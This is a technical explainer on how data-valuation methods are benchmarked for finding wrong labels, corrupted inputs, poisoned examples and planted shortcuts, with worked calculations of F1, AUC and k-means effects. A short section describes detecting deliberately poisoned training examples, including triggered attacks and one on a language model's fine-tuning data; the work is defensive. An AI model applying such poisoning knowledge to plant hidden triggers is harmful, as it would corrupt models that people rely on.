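In OpenDataVal's label-noise task, Jiang and colleagues choose training examples at random, give each one a different label, and keep a list of the changes, so the right answer is known. They leave the validation labels unchanged. Each valuation method then scores the altered training set without access to the list.

To turn the scores into a list of suspected errors, Jiang and colleagues use k-means to split them into two groups. The algorithm looks for the cut-off that minimises the sum of squared distances between the scores and the mean of their own group. The group with the lower mean is the list of suspected errors, and the test result is its F1 score (twice the number of correct flags, divided by the number of all flags plus all planted errors). The procedure doesn't use the noise rate, which someone cleaning a real dataset wouldn't know.

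### What random scores achieve

With 1,000 training examples and a noise rate of 20%, 200 examples have planted errors. If a method assigns values at random, k-means splits the examples roughly in half by value, and the lower 500 contain about 100 of the errors. The F1 score is then 2 × 100 / (500 + 200) = 0.29, which is what Jiang and colleagues report for the random baseline on MiniBooNE. Flagging all 1,000 examples scores slightly higher, at 2 × 200 / (1,000 + 200) = 0.33, although it doesn't separate the mislabelled examples from the rest. In general, flagging a random share $q$ of the examples at noise rate $p$ gives an F1 score of $2pq/(p+q)$, which rises with $q$.

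The table compares these two empty strategies with a simple, useful one, which is to flag every training example whose given label differs from a classifier's prediction. Suppose there are two classes and the classifier predicts the true label for 80% of the examples.

| Noise rate | F1, random half flagged | F1, everything flagged | F1, disagreement with an 80% accurate classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
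| 5% | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.44 |
| 15% | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| 20% | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.62 |

At a noise rate of 20%, the classifier disagrees with 160 of the 200 wrong labels and 160 of the 800 correct ones. At 5%, it still disagrees with 40 of the 50 wrong labels, but also with 190 of the 950 correct ones. An F1 score of 0.29 is no better than random at 20% noise, but three times the random score at 5%. Scores from different noise rates therefore can't be compared directly, and an average over several rates needs its own baseline.

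### How the cut can spoil a good ranking

A method can rank every planted error below every correct example and still get a poor F1 score, because k-means may split the values in the wrong place. Suppose the 200 mislabelled examples all have a value of 0, 400 difficult but correct examples have 0.2, and 400 easy ones have 1. Because 0 and 0.2 are close together, k-means puts them in one group and flags all 600 examples in it. The F1 score is then 2 × 200 / (600 + 200) = 0.5.

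Outliers lower the F1 score more. Suppose ten mislabelled examples have a value of −10, the other 190 have a value of −1, and the 800 correct examples have a value of 1. The total squared distance is about 770 if the cut separates wrong labels from correct ones, but only about 614 if it separates the ten outliers from everything else. The second cut is better by this measure, but it flags only the ten outliers, so the F1 score is 20 / (10 + 200) = 0.10, about a third of the score for random values.

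The AUC is 1 in both cases, since it depends only on the order of the values. It suits a user who will inspect suspects from the bottom of the list and stop when errors become rare. The F1 score suits a user who needs an automatic yes or no for every example, but it tests the valuation method and k-means together, so a low score alone doesn't show which of them failed.

### The 2023 results and a later rerun

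In Jiang and colleagues' comparison, Data-OOB detected wrong labels best on most datasets and at most noise rates. On MiniBooNE at 20% noise, its F1 score was 0.65, compared with 0.53 for the second-best method, KNN Shapley, and 0.29 for random values. KNN Shapley, DVRL, Data Shapley and Beta Shapley ranked in the middle, clearly above the random baseline. The other six methods did about as well as random values: leave-one-out, Data Banzhaf, AME, "InfluenceFunction", LAVA and Volume-based Shapley. Results were similar on the text and image datasets.

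Data-OOB could have scored 0.65 by flagging 200 examples and catching 130 errors, or by flagging 400 and catching 195, so the score doesn't show how many errors it found. The calculation for the 80% classifier helps to interpret the score, because Data-OOB values are votes by classifiers on whether a label is right. A single classifier with an accuracy of about 82% would reach 0.65 by flagging every label it disagreed with. On a hard dataset, then, much of the shortfall from 1 may come from the limits of logistic regression rather than the valuation method.

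Wibiral, Belaid and colleagues (2024), in *LossVal*, reran the test with OpenDataVal's six tabular datasets, sample sizes and four noise rates, and got much lower F1 scores. Their own method, also called LossVal, gives each training example a weight in the loss function and learns these weights while training the model. The table gives their results for wrong labels, averaged over datasets and noise rates. The last column gives the share of planted errors found so far, averaged over a full pass through the examples from lowest value to highest.

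| Method | F1 | Average share found |
|---|---|---|
| LossVal, 30 epochs | 0.544 | 83.1% |
| KNN Shapley | 0.355 | 72.5% |
| Data-OOB | 0.244 | 56.5% |
| DVRL | 0.226 | 53.9% |
| Data Shapley | 0.212 | 53.3% |
| Data Banzhaf | 0.184 | 50.4% |
| Leave-one-out | 0.173 | 50.1% |
| LAVA | 0.099 | 54.8% |
| AME | 0.074 | 50.0% |
| *Random half flagged (calculated)* | 0.19 | 50% |
| *Everything flagged (calculated)* | 0.22 | – |
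| *Perfect ranking (calculated)* | up to 1 | 94% |

(The published table of average shares seems to have its headings for wrong labels and mixed noise the wrong way round. Mixed noise combines wrong labels with corrupted inputs, so its results should lie between the results for each alone, and for nearly every method the column that fits is the one headed "noisy labels". The figures above assume that the two headings should be swapped.)

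Part of the drop comes from averaging over the four noise rates. A random half split scores 0.29 at 20% noise but only 0.19 on average. The base model is the other likely cause. Wibiral and colleagues replaced logistic regression with a neural network with five hidden layers, and most methods trained it for only five epochs, or passes through the data.

KNN Shapley never uses the base model, so its results can help separate the two causes. Its F1 score on MiniBooNE falls by about 30%, from 0.53 in the 2023 comparison at 20% noise to 0.374 in the later average. The random figure falls by about as much, so averaging alone can explain KNN Shapley's drop. Data-OOB falls by about two thirds, from 0.65 to 0.209. Wibiral and colleagues noticed the discrepancy and repeated the Data-OOB runs with logistic regression, which worked much better, although LossVal still did as well or better. Wibiral and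 colleagues made this check only for Data-OOB, so it is unknown how much the neural network hurt Data Shapley or DVRL. Jiang and colleagues had tested other classifiers, but not neural networks.

The two columns also show the effect of the k-means cut. AME's F1 score is far below the random figure, although its ranking is exactly as good as chance. LAVA has the second-lowest F1 score but the fourth-best ranking. F1 scores this low arise when k-means isolates a handful of unusual values, as in the example with ten outliers. This is likely for AME because it gives most examples a value of exactly zero.

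Wibiral and colleagues also ran the test on six regression datasets, where the label is a number instead of a class. There, AME, Data Banzhaf, Data-OOB, leave-one-out and the subsampling influence method all have an F1 score of 0.002, and their ranking results agree to the last digit. Five different methods are unlikely to fail in exactly the same way, so their values were probably all equal or undefined, in which case the result comes from the set-up and is weak evidence of how well the methods detect errors.

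LossVal succeeds at finding wrong labels in much the same way as Data-OOB does, by checking whether a model's prediction matches the label. LossVal's full loss multiplies the weighted prediction loss by a transport distance between the training and validation inputs. When Wibiral and colleagues removed the transport distance, the F1 score for finding wrong labels barely changed, from 0.544 to 0.546. The remaining loss is a weighted sum, $\sum_i w_i\ell_i$, where $\ell_i$ is the model's loss on training example $i$. The derivative of this sum with respect to $w_i$ is $\ell_i$, so training lowers the weight fastest for the examples that the model fits worst.

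### Self-influence

The *dattri* benchmark tests attribution methods on the same task. Deng and colleagues rank the examples by self-influence, which is each example's attribution score for the model's output on that same example. They then compute the AUC of the ranking, so they need neither a validation set nor a cut-off.

The simplest method in the benchmark, Grad-Dot, shows why self-influence can reveal wrong labels. It multiplies the gradient for the training example by the gradient for the output of interest. When both belong to the same example, the score is the squared length of one gradient:

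$$g_i^{\top}g_i=\lVert g_i\rVert^2$$

For a two-class logistic regression, this equals $(1-p_i)^2\lVert x_i\rVert^2$, where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to the example's label. If the model gives a correct label a probability of 0.95, the first factor is 0.0025. If someone changes the label and the model still gives the original label a probability of 0.95, $p_i$ falls to 0.05 and the factor becomes 0.9025, which is 361 times as large.

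Grad-Cos, a variant, divides the product by the lengths of both gradients, which gives the cosine of the angle between them. The angle between a gradient and itself is zero, so every self-score is exactly 1:

$$\frac{g_i^{\top}g_i}{\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert g_i\rVert}=1$$

Grad-Cos divides out the length of the gradient, which is the part that matters for this task, so it must do no better than chance here, as Deng and colleagues point out. It keeps the rest of the gradient, so it may still be able to compare the effects of different training examples on a given output.

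Deng and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on 5,000 MNIST digits. Most methods, though not Grad-Cos, beat chance on both models, and some had an AUC close to 1. They also trained ResNet-9, an image network with 4.83 million parameters, on 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, where all the methods did much worse. Only TRAK, which compresses gradients with a random projection and can average over several trained models, beat chance. Several versions of the influence function ran out of time or memory.

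One probable reason is that a large network can memorise wrong labels, giving even these a probability close to 1. The factor $(1-p_i)^2$ is then tiny for correct and wrong labels alike, so gradient lengths no longer separate them well. MNIST digits are also much easier to classify than CIFAR-10 photographs, so a wrong label stands out more on MNIST.

These results may be somewhat optimistic, since Deng and colleagues tried several settings for many of the methods and recorded the best performance. Someone with a real dataset can't choose settings this way, because they have no list of planted errors to check against.

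### Wrong labels that do little harm

If every wrong label lowered accuracy, a method that detects wrong labels well would also detect harmful examples well. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (Zhang, Oettershagen and colleagues, 2026) tests the two abilities separately. It computes values for nearest-neighbour classifiers with two utilities. The soft-label utility is the share of the five nearest training examples that have the correct label, as in OpenDataVal's KNN Shapley. The hard-label utility is 1 if the majority of the five have the correct label and 0 otherwise.

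Suppose a held-out photograph shows a cat, and its five nearest training examples are also cats, but one is mislabelled as a dog. Correcting that label raises the soft-label utility from 0.8 to 1. The hard-label utility stays at 1 because most of the neighbours were already labelled as cats. If the five neighbours are instead two correctly labelled cats, two dogs and the mislabelled cat, the correction raises the soft-label utility from 0.4 to 0.6 and the hard-label utility from 0 to 1. Each wrong label among the neighbours lowers the soft-label utility by the same amount, but lowers the hard-label utility only if it changes the predicted label.

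Zhang and colleagues changed 5% of the training labels in each of twelve datasets and flagged the lowest-valued examples. The average F1 score across datasets was 0.33 for soft-label Shapley values, 0.21 for hard-label Shapley values, 0.17 for hard-label Banzhaf values and 0.05 for random values. Both Shapley versions weight training-set sizes in the same way, so most of soft-label Shapley's advantage over hard-label Banzhaf comes from the utility, not from using Shapley instead of Banzhaf.

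The individual figures deserve some caution. Zhang and colleagues say they flagged as many examples as they had planted errors, but their recall is always twice their precision, which implies that they flagged twice as many. Even a perfect method would then get an F1 score of only 0.67. All the recall values that didn't vary between runs are multiples of 1/11, which suggests that each run had only eleven planted errors.

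In their second experiment, Zhang and colleagues changed the labels of the lowest-valued examples and measured the classifier's accuracy as they did so. With soft-label values, many of these examples were planted errors, but accuracy often stayed the same after the first few changes. Accuracy rose significantly with hard-label Banzhaf values, even though the examples were often not planted errors. They explain that a wrong label surrounded by many correct ones stands out but rarely changes a prediction. They recommend soft-label values for finding errors and hard-label values for improving a model, especially when experts must check each suspect example and their time is expensive.

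The second experiment probably favours the hard-label values, because they are based on the same majority vote that determines the final accuracy, and Zhang and colleagues appear to use the same held-out examples to compute the values and measure the result. An increase in accuracy also doesn't show that the new labels are right. If an example's original label was correct, changing it introduced an error that improved accuracy on the held-out examples, so the example was harmful in this training set but not mislabelled.

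The result still matters for OpenDataVal, where the F1 score counts every planted error equally, so a method that ignored the harmless ones would lose points. This could partly explain the poor performance of methods based on accuracy, such as Data Banzhaf and leave-one-out, in addition to the coarse validation set and the limited number of trained models.

### Planted errors and human errors

Detecting mislabelled examples doesn't require a theory of data value, and many of the best detectors don't use one. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) compares detectors that use only the predictions a classifier makes during ordinary training. It describes each detector by three choices: whether to judge an example with a classifier trained on it, how to measure the classifier's disagreement with the label, and how to combine the measurements over time.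 Data-OOB would fit this scheme as a detector that counts wrong predictions by classifiers that weren't trained on the example.

Their most consistent detector averages the predicted probabilities over all epochs and then compares the given label with its strongest rival. If $\bar p_{ik}$ is the average probability of class $k$ for example $i$, the score is

$$s_i=\max_{k\neq y_i}\log\bar p_{ik}-\log\bar p_{iy_i}$$

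A positive score means the classifier gave another class a higher average probability than the labelled class. An image labelled "dog" with average probabilities of 0.3 for "dog" and 0.6 for "cat" scores log 2, or about 0.69.

Pickler and colleagues flag exactly as many examples as there are errors and report the share of errors missed. Precision, recall and the F1 score are then equal, so missing 7% of the errors means an F1 score of 0.93. The table shows their detector's results on planted errors and on errors that people or automatic systems made when labelling the images. For CIFAR-10N, people relabelled the CIFAR-10 photographs, producing one version with few errors and another with many. Clothing1M and Food-101N are large collections of clothing and food photographs.

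| Dataset and kind of error | Noise rate | Errors missed | Missed by random flagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, planted, any other class | 20% | 7.2% | 80% |
| CIFAR-10, planted, any other class | 50% | 5.7% | 50% |
| CIFAR-10, planted, one fixed other class | 20% | 6.1% | 80% |
| CIFAR-10N, human, few errors | 9% | 23.4% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10N, human, many errors | 40% | 12.6% | 60% |
| Clothing1M, real | 38% | 28.4% | 62% |
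| Food-101N, real | 19% | 35.1% | 81% |

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10N make the fairest comparison between planted and human errors, because the photographs and the network are the same. The detector missed about twice as many human errors, at a rate of 40%, as planted errors at rates of 20% and 50%. Planted errors are random, so they are as likely to fall on a clear photograph of a ship as on a blurred one. People probably make more of their mistakes on ambiguous photographs, where the classifier is also unsure.

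Detection results also depend on how experimenters plant the errors. On CIFAR-100, Pickler and colleagues changed 20% of the labels, in one test to any other class and in another to one fixed partner class. A detector that averages the ordinary cross-entropy loss, which depends only on the probability of the given label, missed 9.8% of the errors in the first test and 47.1% in the second. The detector with the rival comparison missed 9.5% and 17.7%.

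When a fifth of a class has the same wrong label, the classifier learns to give that label a fair amount of probability. Suppose it gives a mislabelled image 0.3 for the wrong label and 0.6 for the true one. A difficult image with a correct label might also get 0.3 for its label, with the rest spread thinly over dozens of classes. The cross-entropy loss is the same for both images, but only the mislabelled one has a high probability for another label. Seven of OpenDataVal's nine datasets have just two classes, so its results can hardly show whether a method handles both cases.

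Data-OOB scores each example with classifiers that haven't seen it, which is not clearly an advantage either. Such classifiers can't have memorised the example's label, but each learns from less data. Pickler and colleagues tried one of their margin-based detectors both ways. With planted errors at 20% on CIFAR-10, it missed 7.1% when the classifier had trained on the examples and 7.9% when it had not. With errors from one fixed class, the figures were 8.3% and 18.7%, and on the CIFAR-10N version with few errors, they were 23.9% and 25.7%.

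A better classifier narrows the gap between planted and human errors. Kuan and Mueller (2022), in *Model-Agnostic Label Quality Scoring to Detect Real-World Label Errors*, used predictions from classifiers that had not trained on the examples being scored. The most accurate classifier was a Swin Transformer, a modern image network. They measured lift, which is how many times more common errors are among the flagged examples than in the whole dataset. In the CIFAR-10N version with few errors, 9.01% of the labels are wrong, so the highest possible lift is 1/0.0901 = 11.1. Ranking examples by the predicted probability of their given label reached that maximum for the first hundred, so all hundred were errors.

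When the number of flagged examples equalled the number of errors, the detector's lift was 10.34, or 93% of the maximum. It therefore missed about 7% of the errors, compared with 23.4% for Pickler and colleagues' best overall detector, which used a nine-layer network. On a version of CIFAR-10 with synthetic errors, the same calculation gives a miss rate of about 1.4%.

Kuan and Mueller also found a detector whose usefulness depended on the kind of error. It ignores the given label and flags the images for which the classifier's probabilities are most spread out. On Food-101N it was the best of seven scores for the first hundred examples, with a lift of 5.37. On CIFAR-10 with synthetic errors its lift was 0.10, a tenth of what picking images at random would give, so testing it only on synthetic errors would have hidden its usefulness. Synthetic errors always replace a right class with a wrong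 one, but real collections also contain pictures that belong to none of the classes, and a classifier tends to be unsure about those whatever their label. Kuan and Mueller saw a similar pattern in another score that takes uncertainty into account.

None of these comparisons on real errors includes Data Shapley, Data-OOB or any other data value, so we don't know how the OpenDataVal ranking would change on human errors. Methods that use a validation set may also lose the advantage of having clean labels in it. OpenDataVal plants errors only in the training set, but in a real project the same people would usually have labelled both sets. A repeated mistake, such as labelling every wolf as a dog, would then appear in both, and a training example with that mistake could get a high value because it helps the model match the wrong validation labels. Pickler and colleagues tuned their classifiers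 on validation data with wrong labels because a clean set would take manual work.

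## Other planted faults: corrupted inputs, poisoned examples and shortcuts

A training example can also have the right label but a bad input, like a photograph from a faulty camera. To imitate this in OpenDataVal's second detection task, Jiang and colleagues choose 5, 10, 15 or 20% of the training examples at random and add random errors from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution to every number in the input, leaving the labels unchanged. The scoring is the same as for wrong labels, with k-means and the F1 score, so randomly assigned data values again get about 0.29 at a noise rate of 20%.

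### Noise in the inputs

The paper's main text describes the noise as standard Gaussian, which has a standard deviation of 1, but the appendix gives a standard deviation of 2. The difference matters because Jiang and colleagues rescale the tabular datasets so that each feature (each number in the input) has a standard deviation of 1.

Suppose the features are independent and normally distributed. In a six-feature dataset such as electricity, the average squared distance from a clean training example to the validation examples is about 12, and it typically varies by about 3.5 between training examples. The average rises to 18 for examples corrupted with the smaller noise and to 36 for those with the larger noise. Many examples with the smaller noise would look normal, but most with the larger noise would stand out. With 50 features, as in MiniBooNE, the averages are 100, 150 and 300 and the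 variation is about 10, so even the smaller noise should be easy to see. The text and image embeddings are not rescaled, so the same noise could be slight or overwhelming in those datasets.

LAVA, which is based on optimal transport, led this task by a wide margin on most datasets, including text and images, although its scores varied a lot between datasets. Data-OOB, Data Shapley, Beta Shapley and KNN Shapley also beat random values. The other six methods did no better than random, including DVRL, which had clearly beaten random values on wrong labels.

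Volume-based Shapley uses only the inputs, so it should at least react to corrupted ones, but it fails here because it values examples by how much space they add to the set. Noise usually makes an input longer and so adds space. The method should therefore tend to give corrupted examples higher values than clean ones, when this task requires lower values.

LAVA's results on the two tasks make sense given how it measures distance. *CAVA* (Mai, Lin and Nguyen, 2026) describes LAVA's cost as the sum of an input part and a label part. The input part is the distance between two examples, so adding noise to an input raises it directly. The label part is the distance between two groups, such as all training examples labelled "cat" and all validation examples labelled "dog". Changing one example's label only replaces one group distance with another, so the cost barely changes if the classes overlap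 heavily. This fits what Jiang and colleagues suggest about LAVA's default distance, although they did not test this with other distances.

### One score for two kinds of fault

*KAIROS* proposes a score with one part for inputs and another for labels. The input part compares a training example's average similarity to the $m$ validation examples with its average similarity to the other training examples:

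$$a_i=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}k(\tilde x_j,x_i)-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}k(x_j,x_i)$$

The similarity $k$ is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Suppose a share $p$ of the training inputs is corrupted and the validation inputs are clean. Write $s_{cc}$ for the average similarity of two clean inputs, $s_{ff}$ for two corrupted ones, and $s_{cf}$ for one of each. The average score is then $p(s_{cc}-s_{cf})$ for clean examples and $p(s_{cf}-s_{ff})$ for corrupted ones, which makes the gap between them

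$$p\,(s_{cc}+s_{ff}-2s_{cf})$$

The bracket is the squared maximum mean discrepancy, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, and it is never negative. Corrupted examples therefore score lower on average whenever the corruption changes the distribution of inputs. Rare faults are harder to find because the gap shrinks in proportion to $p$, while the sampling error from a small validation set does not.

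The label part uses a classifier trained on the validation set. It takes the classifier's probabilities for an input, compares them with a list that has 1 for the given label and 0 for every other class, and returns minus the distance between the two. With two classes and a classifier that gives the true class a probability of 0.9, a correct label scores −0.14 and a wrong one −1.27. The final score gives the input part a weight of 0.97 and the label part 0.03, which roughly balances their different scales. (The algorithm printed in the paper swaps the weights and omits the minus sign, which would give mislabelled examples the higher values. The description here follows the derivation.)

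The experiments in *KAIROS* ran inside OpenDataVal on two image datasets (CIFAR-10 and STL-10) and two text datasets (IMDB and AG News). One fifth of the training examples had faults. In the tests of corrupted inputs, images had random noise and texts had randomly replaced words. Each result is a curve of the share of faulty examples found as a user inspects the training set in order from lowest to highest value.

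Across four datasets and two kinds of fault, KAIROS came first in six of eight comparisons with LAVA, Data-OOB, DVRL and KNN Shapley, and second in the other two. LAVA was competitive on some corrupted inputs and Data-OOB on some wrong labels, but neither did well on both. On AG News with replaced words, every method except KAIROS was close to random. The paper lists mixtures of the two faults as a task but reports results only for each fault separately.

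These results come from the paper that introduced KAIROS, the winning method, and the set-up favoured it in some ways. To save time, the comparison ran Data-OOB with 100 models instead of 1,000, which gives about 37 votes per example and a standard error of up to 0.08. That error is small compared with the effect of a wrong label, but it could hide smaller differences. Data-OOB also doesn't use the 300 clean validation examples, whereas KAIROS trains a classifier on them. KAIROS's advantage over LAVA is harder to attribute to the set-up, because LAVA uses the validation examples too. In a separate test with corrupted IMDB reviews, LAVA needed 9,000 validation examples to reach the point where 77% of the fifth it valued lowest were faulty, while KAIROS needed 30. Random values would give 20%.

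### Poisoned examples

Poisoned examples are training examples that someone has deliberately altered to make the model misbehave, sometimes only when an input contains a particular trigger. *KAIROS* includes four tests with poisoned examples. Two use photographs, with 3% of the training examples poisoned, and two use text, with 10% poisoned.

LAVA did poorly on one image attack and one text attack. It was slightly better than KAIROS early in the inspection on the other image attack, and about equal to it on the other text attack. Data-OOB did poorly on one image attack and one text attack. It was not run on the last attack, which targeted a language model's fine-tuning data, because training hundreds of such models would take too much computation. KNN Shapley and DVRL were weaker than KAIROS throughout.

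Data-OOB probably fails in these cases because it checks whether other models agree with a label, which doesn't reveal attacks that leave the labels correct.

Poisoning also raises a problem with how data value is defined. If the validation set contains no triggers, a poisoned example may not lower validation accuracy. Its exact Shapley value could then be ordinary, and a method that estimated this value perfectly would fail the test. The example would count as harmful only if the utility included cases where the attack takes effect.

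### When the faulty examples look best

Complementary labels produce a more extreme failure. A complementary label names a class that the example does not belong to, so a photo of a cat might be labeled "not a truck". These labels are quick to collect because ruling out one class is often easier than choosing the right one. A label is faulty if it rules out the true class, as "not a cat" does for a cat. Mai and colleagues tested what happens when a valuation method treats complementary labels as ordinary ones, so that "not a cat" counts as "cat".

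Suppose there are $M$ classes and a share $\eta$ of the labels is faulty, with the remaining labels spread evenly over the other classes. Among photographs of cats, a share $\eta$ then carries the label "cat" and a share $(1-\eta)/(M-1)$ carries each other label. A classifier trained on these labels learns roughly these probabilities. Mai and colleagues used a version of Data-OOB that scores each example by the average probability its label gets from models not trained on it, so faulty examples score about $\eta$ and sound ones about $(1-\eta)/(M-1)$. The two are equal when

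$$\eta=\frac{1-\eta}{M-1}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \eta=\frac{1}{M}$$

Above this rate, "cat" is the most common label for cats, so the faulty examples look the most trustworthy, while below it "cat" is the rarest label and they look suspicious. The turning point is 10% for ten classes and 5% for twenty, because the sound labels are divided among more classes. The table compares the calculated scores with the measured AUC, which is 0 if every faulty example ranks above every sound one. The ten-class dataset is CIFAR-10, and the twenty-class one is CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into twenty groups.

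| Classes | Noise rate | Expected score, faulty | Expected score, sound | Data-OOB AUC | LAVA-style AUC | KNN Shapley AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 0.050 | 0.106 | 1.000 | 0.041 | 0.000 |
| 10 | 15% | 0.150 | 0.094 | 0.001 | 0.906 | 0.000 |
| 10 | 25% | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.000 | 0.995 | 0.000 |
| 20 | 5% | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.506 | 0.447 | 0.005 |
| 20 | 15% | 0.150 | 0.045 | 0.006 | 0.852 | 0.003 |
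| 20 | 25% | 0.250 | 0.039 | 0.002 | 0.940 | 0.002 |

KNN Shapley fails at every rate because it compares training labels with ordinary validation labels. A cat with the faulty label "cat" matches the cats in the validation set, while a sound label never matches.

The LAVA-style score's results reverse at the same rates as Data-OOB's, but in the opposite direction. This is because Mai and colleagues treat a low transport cost as suspicious, presumably on the grounds that a correct complementary label should fit the validation data badly. The usual LAVA convention is to treat a high cost as suspicious, which would make the results reverse in the same direction as Data-OOB's.

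The figures are so close to 0 and 1 partly because the inputs came from a network trained on the true labels of the same photographs. Mai and colleagues repeated the LAVA-style test with features from CLIP, a general image model not trained on those labels. On CIFAR-10, the AUC rose more gradually, from 0.40 at 5% noise to 0.50 at 10% and 0.77 at 25%, but the turning point was the same.

Human errors in complementary labels are usually rarer than $1/M$. Crowdworkers got 3.98% of the labels wrong in a dataset with ten classes and 2.32% in one with twenty. Data-OOB worked well on both, with AUCs of 0.965 and 0.869. But a small change in the noise rate can greatly change the results. On CIFAR-10 with 5% faulty labels, removing the examples with the lowest Data-OOB values raised a model's accuracy from 38.7% to as much as 82.0%. With 10% faulty labels, removal raised it only from 7.9% to 11.0%.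 Across OpenDataVal's four noise rates, from 5 to 20%, Data-OOB would go from a nearly perfect result to a completely reversed one.

Ordinary label noise also has a turning point. If experimenters change a share $p$ of the labels to random other classes, the true label remains the most common one until $p$ reaches $1-1/M$, where $M$ is the number of classes. This threshold is 50% for two classes and 90% for ten. OpenDataVal's noise rates are well below it, so its results don't show that the ranking can reverse.

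The method that Mai and colleagues propose, also called CAVA, flags an example if the named class is the most likely one given the clean validation data. Suppose there are ten classes, 5% of the labels are faulty, and a classifier based on those data misclassifies 10% of the photographs. The method then catches 90% of the faulty labels, or 4.5% of all examples. It flags a sound label only when the classifier wrongly predicts the named class, which happens for 0.95 × 0.1 / 9, or about 1.1% of all examples. About 81% of the flagged examples are therefore faulty. CAVA's measured AUC was at least 0.997 in every setting in the table.

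CAVA also solves a transport problem, but omitting that step changed the AUC by at most 0.006, and an ordinary classifier fitted to the validation set detected the faults equally well. The improvement comes from using the correct meaning of the labels, which no general-purpose data value can do unless that meaning is supplied as an input.

### Shortcuts with known causes

Researchers can similarly test an attribution method by planting a cue that is likely to lead a model to learn a shortcut. A shortcut is a decision rule that works on some data but fails elsewhere, such as recognising a fruit by a mark in the corner of the picture. For *quanda*, a software toolkit for evaluating attribution methods, Bareeva, Yolcu and colleagues (2024) added a yellow box to 20% of the pomegranate images in Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. They then trained a ResNet-18 image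 network on the altered data.

If the network now recognises pomegranates by the box, the training images with boxes are responsible. The test therefore checks whether the method gives the training images with boxes the highest attribution scores for new images with a box. A network might still recognise a pomegranate by its fruit, so the toolkit lets users leave out test images where the box probably made no difference.

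Bareeva and colleagues measure the ranking by the area under the precision-recall curve, roughly the average precision as a user works down the list and finds more of the boxed images. The usual AUC would be misleading because only about 100 of Tiny ImageNet's 100,000 training images have a box. These are a fifth of the 500 pomegranates. A method that ranks all the pomegranates first and ignores the boxes would have an AUC of 0.998, because nearly all the other images are not pomegranates, but its precision would be only about 0.2.

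Bareeva and colleagues demonstrated the test on a random baseline and four attribution methods, including TRAK and an influence function. The toolkit's page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, lists a ready-made version of the test that uses MNIST digits.

An advantage of the test is that the planted examples are correctly labelled, since a picture of a pomegranate with a box added still shows a pomegranate. A label checker such as Data-OOB would have no basis for flagging it. But a method could pass just by finding training images that look like the test image, because images with yellow boxes resemble one another. As a partial check, the toolkit can replace the network's parameters with random ones and test whether the scores change. Scores that stay the same have little to do with what the network learned. A more direct check would be to retrain the network without the boxed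 images and see whether its predictions for the test images change.

Success on any of these tests is good evidence that a method responds to the planted fault when the fault rate and validation data are similar to those in the test. It is much weaker evidence that the method can find harmful examples in general, because finding a harmless fault raises the detection score as much as finding a harmful one.

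## Removing and adding examples in order of value

OpenDataVal's other two tasks retrain the model to measure how training examples affect it. Finding every wrong label does not show whether any of those labels affected the model. Jiang and colleagues rank the training examples by value, remove or add them in that order, and record the retrained classifier's test accuracy as they go. In both tasks, 20% of the training labels are wrong.

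### Two ends of one sequence

Number the examples by value from the highest, $\pi_1$, to the lowest, $\pi_n$, and let $\text{perf}_k$ be the test accuracy of a model trained without the $k$ highest-valued examples. The removal score is the average accuracy over the first $K$ removals:

$$R=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\text{perf}_k,\qquad K=\lfloor 0.2\,n\rfloor$$

With 1,000 examples, $K$ is 200. A lower score is better, because a good ranking removes the most helpful examples first. Jiang and colleagues retrain after every five removals instead of every one to save computation.

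The addition task starts with an empty training set and adds the lowest-valued examples first. A set of the $k$ lowest-valued examples is also what remains after removing the $n-k$ highest-valued ones, so the addition score uses the same accuracies:

$$A=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\text{perf}_{n-k}$$

A lower score is better here too, because the most harmful examples should come first.

Both scores therefore come from one removal sequence, which runs from the full training set to the empty one. The removal task uses the training sets with 999 down to 800 examples, and the addition task uses those with 200 down to 1. The removal task keeps the middle 600 examples of the ranking in every training set, and the addition task never includes them. Shuffling these examples among themselves would change neither score, so the two tasks don't test the order within that 60% of the ranking.

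Every training set in the sequence also consists of the lowest-valued examples. Neither task trains a model on only the highest-valued examples, as someone choosing data for a new model normally would.

### What label noise does to each test

Suppose a method detects wrong labels perfectly but cannot distinguish between correctly labelled examples. It ranks the 200 mislabelled examples below the 800 correctly labelled ones and orders each group at random. The table shows the share of wrong labels in the training set as the highest-valued examples are removed.

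| Examples left | Task that counts this stage | Wrong labels, perfect detector | Wrong labels, random values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | – | 20% | 20% |
| 900 | Removal | 22% | 20% |
| 800 | Removal | 25% | 20% |
| 500 | Neither | 40% | 20% |
| 400 | Neither | 50% | 20% |
| 200 | Addition | 100% | 20% |
| 100 | Addition | 100% | 20% |

In the addition task, the model is trained only on examples with wrong labels. With two classes, reversing every label flips the sign of a logistic regression's weights and so reverses all its predictions. If 200 correctly labeled examples would give 80% accuracy, the same examples with reversed labels give 20%. If examples were instead added in random order, about 160 of the 200 would have correct labels, and the model could still learn the right rule.

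Accuracy this low is hard to get without wrong labels. If the first 200 examples were all labeled correctly but belonged to one class, the model would always predict that class and be right on half of a balanced test set. To get accuracy far below 50%, the model has to learn the opposite of the right rule, and the easiest way to make that happen is to train it on the planted errors. The addition task therefore largely repeats the detection task, but without the k-means cut.

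Data-OOB has a further advantage in this task because it gives its lowest values to examples that logistic regressions misclassify when trained without them. Some of these examples have correct labels but lie on the wrong side of the boundary between the classes. A logistic regression trained only on examples that other logistic regressions misclassify should learn roughly the opposite rule, whether or not the labels are correct. Giving a low value to a rare, useful example, as if it were mislabeled, can therefore improve Data-OOB's addition score.

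The removal task is much less sensitive to detection. The perfect detector removes 200 correct examples, which raises the share of wrong labels only from 20% to 25%, and the share averages about 22% over the whole task. The right rule still fits the labels best, but the labels are weaker evidence for it. The information per example in a two-class problem is roughly proportional to $(1-2\eta)^2$, where $\eta$ is the noise rate. By this measure, 800 examples with 25% noise carry about as much information as 800 × 0.25 / 0.36 = 556 examples with 20% noise.

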